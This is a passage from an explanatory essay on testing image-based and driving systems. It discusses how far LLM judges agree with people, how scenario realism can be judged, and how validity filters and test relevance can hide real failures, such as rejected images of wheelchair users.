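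Trusting several judges whenever they agree is risky, because they may agree with one another but not with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three models compared pairs of images to decide which showed a cultural value more strongly. Their kappa with one another was 0.55, but the best of them reached only 0.30 with the majority of people, and the other two reached 0.12 to 0.14. People called the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the majority of the models did so in only 5. The question was subjective, and people often disagreed with one another too, but the result is still a reason to ask a judge whether a pedestrian is present rather than how realistic the pedestrian looks.

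Testers of driving systems do want to know whether simulated scenarios are realistic. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025) ask language models to judge this, then alter the scenarios slightly and ask again. Some models' judgements were more robust than others'. The researchers suggest that a model's judgements could also guide the generation of new scenarios. This carries the same risk as adding DAIV's score to DeepXplore, because the search would favour unrealistic scenarios that the model wrongly classifies as realistic.

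Studies of generated driving tests seldom use human judgement as their main evidence. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 studies, found that researchers often used human evaluation, especially visual inspection, but that 62 of the studies mainly compared a new method with earlier ones.

### Correct but irrelevant

An image can pass every validity and labelling check and still be a poor test. DLFuzz had one of the best results in the comparison of five generators, with 99% of its handwritten digits counting as real failures. It did this by adding faint noise to existing digits, which people could still read easily. Pens and scanners are unlikely to produce that noise, so retraining a network to resist it might not help anyone who uses the product.

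In the snowy power line images, the editing model added Canadian weather to Korean equipment. Snow is relevant because the company has customers in different climates. But if Canadian utilities use different insulators, a snow-covered Korean insulator is a valid, correctly labelled image of equipment that the network will never be used on there. A validator can't detect this problem, because it depends on where the customer will use the system as well as on the image.

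To judge relevance, the tester has to check the operational design domain and field recordings, which show how often snow falls and what it looks like on the system's camera. Some irrelevant images, such as one of a pedestrian carrying an umbrella on a cloudless night, break no condition stated in the domain. Someone who knows the roads has to decide how much each one matters.

### When the filter removes what the tester is looking for

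A validator trained on known images tends to reject new kinds of image, which are often the ones a tester most needs. Weissl and colleagues say that test generation aims to find unseen inputs that expose behaviour that the training data do not represent. Dola and colleagues explain that a low score from the validator means the classifier had too few training examples of that kind of image. Such an image may be meaningless, but it may also be one the classifier is especially likely to get wrong.

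Suppose 1 in 500 training images for a pedestrian detector shows a wheelchair user, and the autoencoder reconstructs all of those images badly. A validator with a target false-alarm rate of 1% could reject every image of a wheelchair user and still be well below it. The test set would then produce fewer failures, and the tester might conclude that the detector detects wheelchair users reliably.

Dola and colleagues still have a reasonable argument for filtering. Nobody can guarantee a network's accuracy on images unlike its training data, so failures on such images are weak evidence about whether it learned its task. They suggest building the validator into the product, where it would return an error for unfamiliar inputs instead of passing them to the network, much as a square-root routine might reject negative numbers. Testers would test the network on images that the validator accepts,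 and test the validator itself on a much wider range.

This could work well for a program that sorts scanned forms, because a clerk can read the forms it rejects. A car can't ignore a person in a wheelchair just because the image is unfamiliar. It has to slow down or stop, so the rejected images test how the car behaves when its validator gives a warning.

During testing, using a validator to rank images is safer than using it to delete them. The tester can start with the failures it ranks as most familiar, then have people examine a random sample of the rejected images. Among the DeepJanus house numbers that SelfOracle rejected, people agreed on the validity of 75, and 46 of those were valid. A tester who looked at ten of the 75 would almost certainly have noticed that the validator was rejecting readable numbers.
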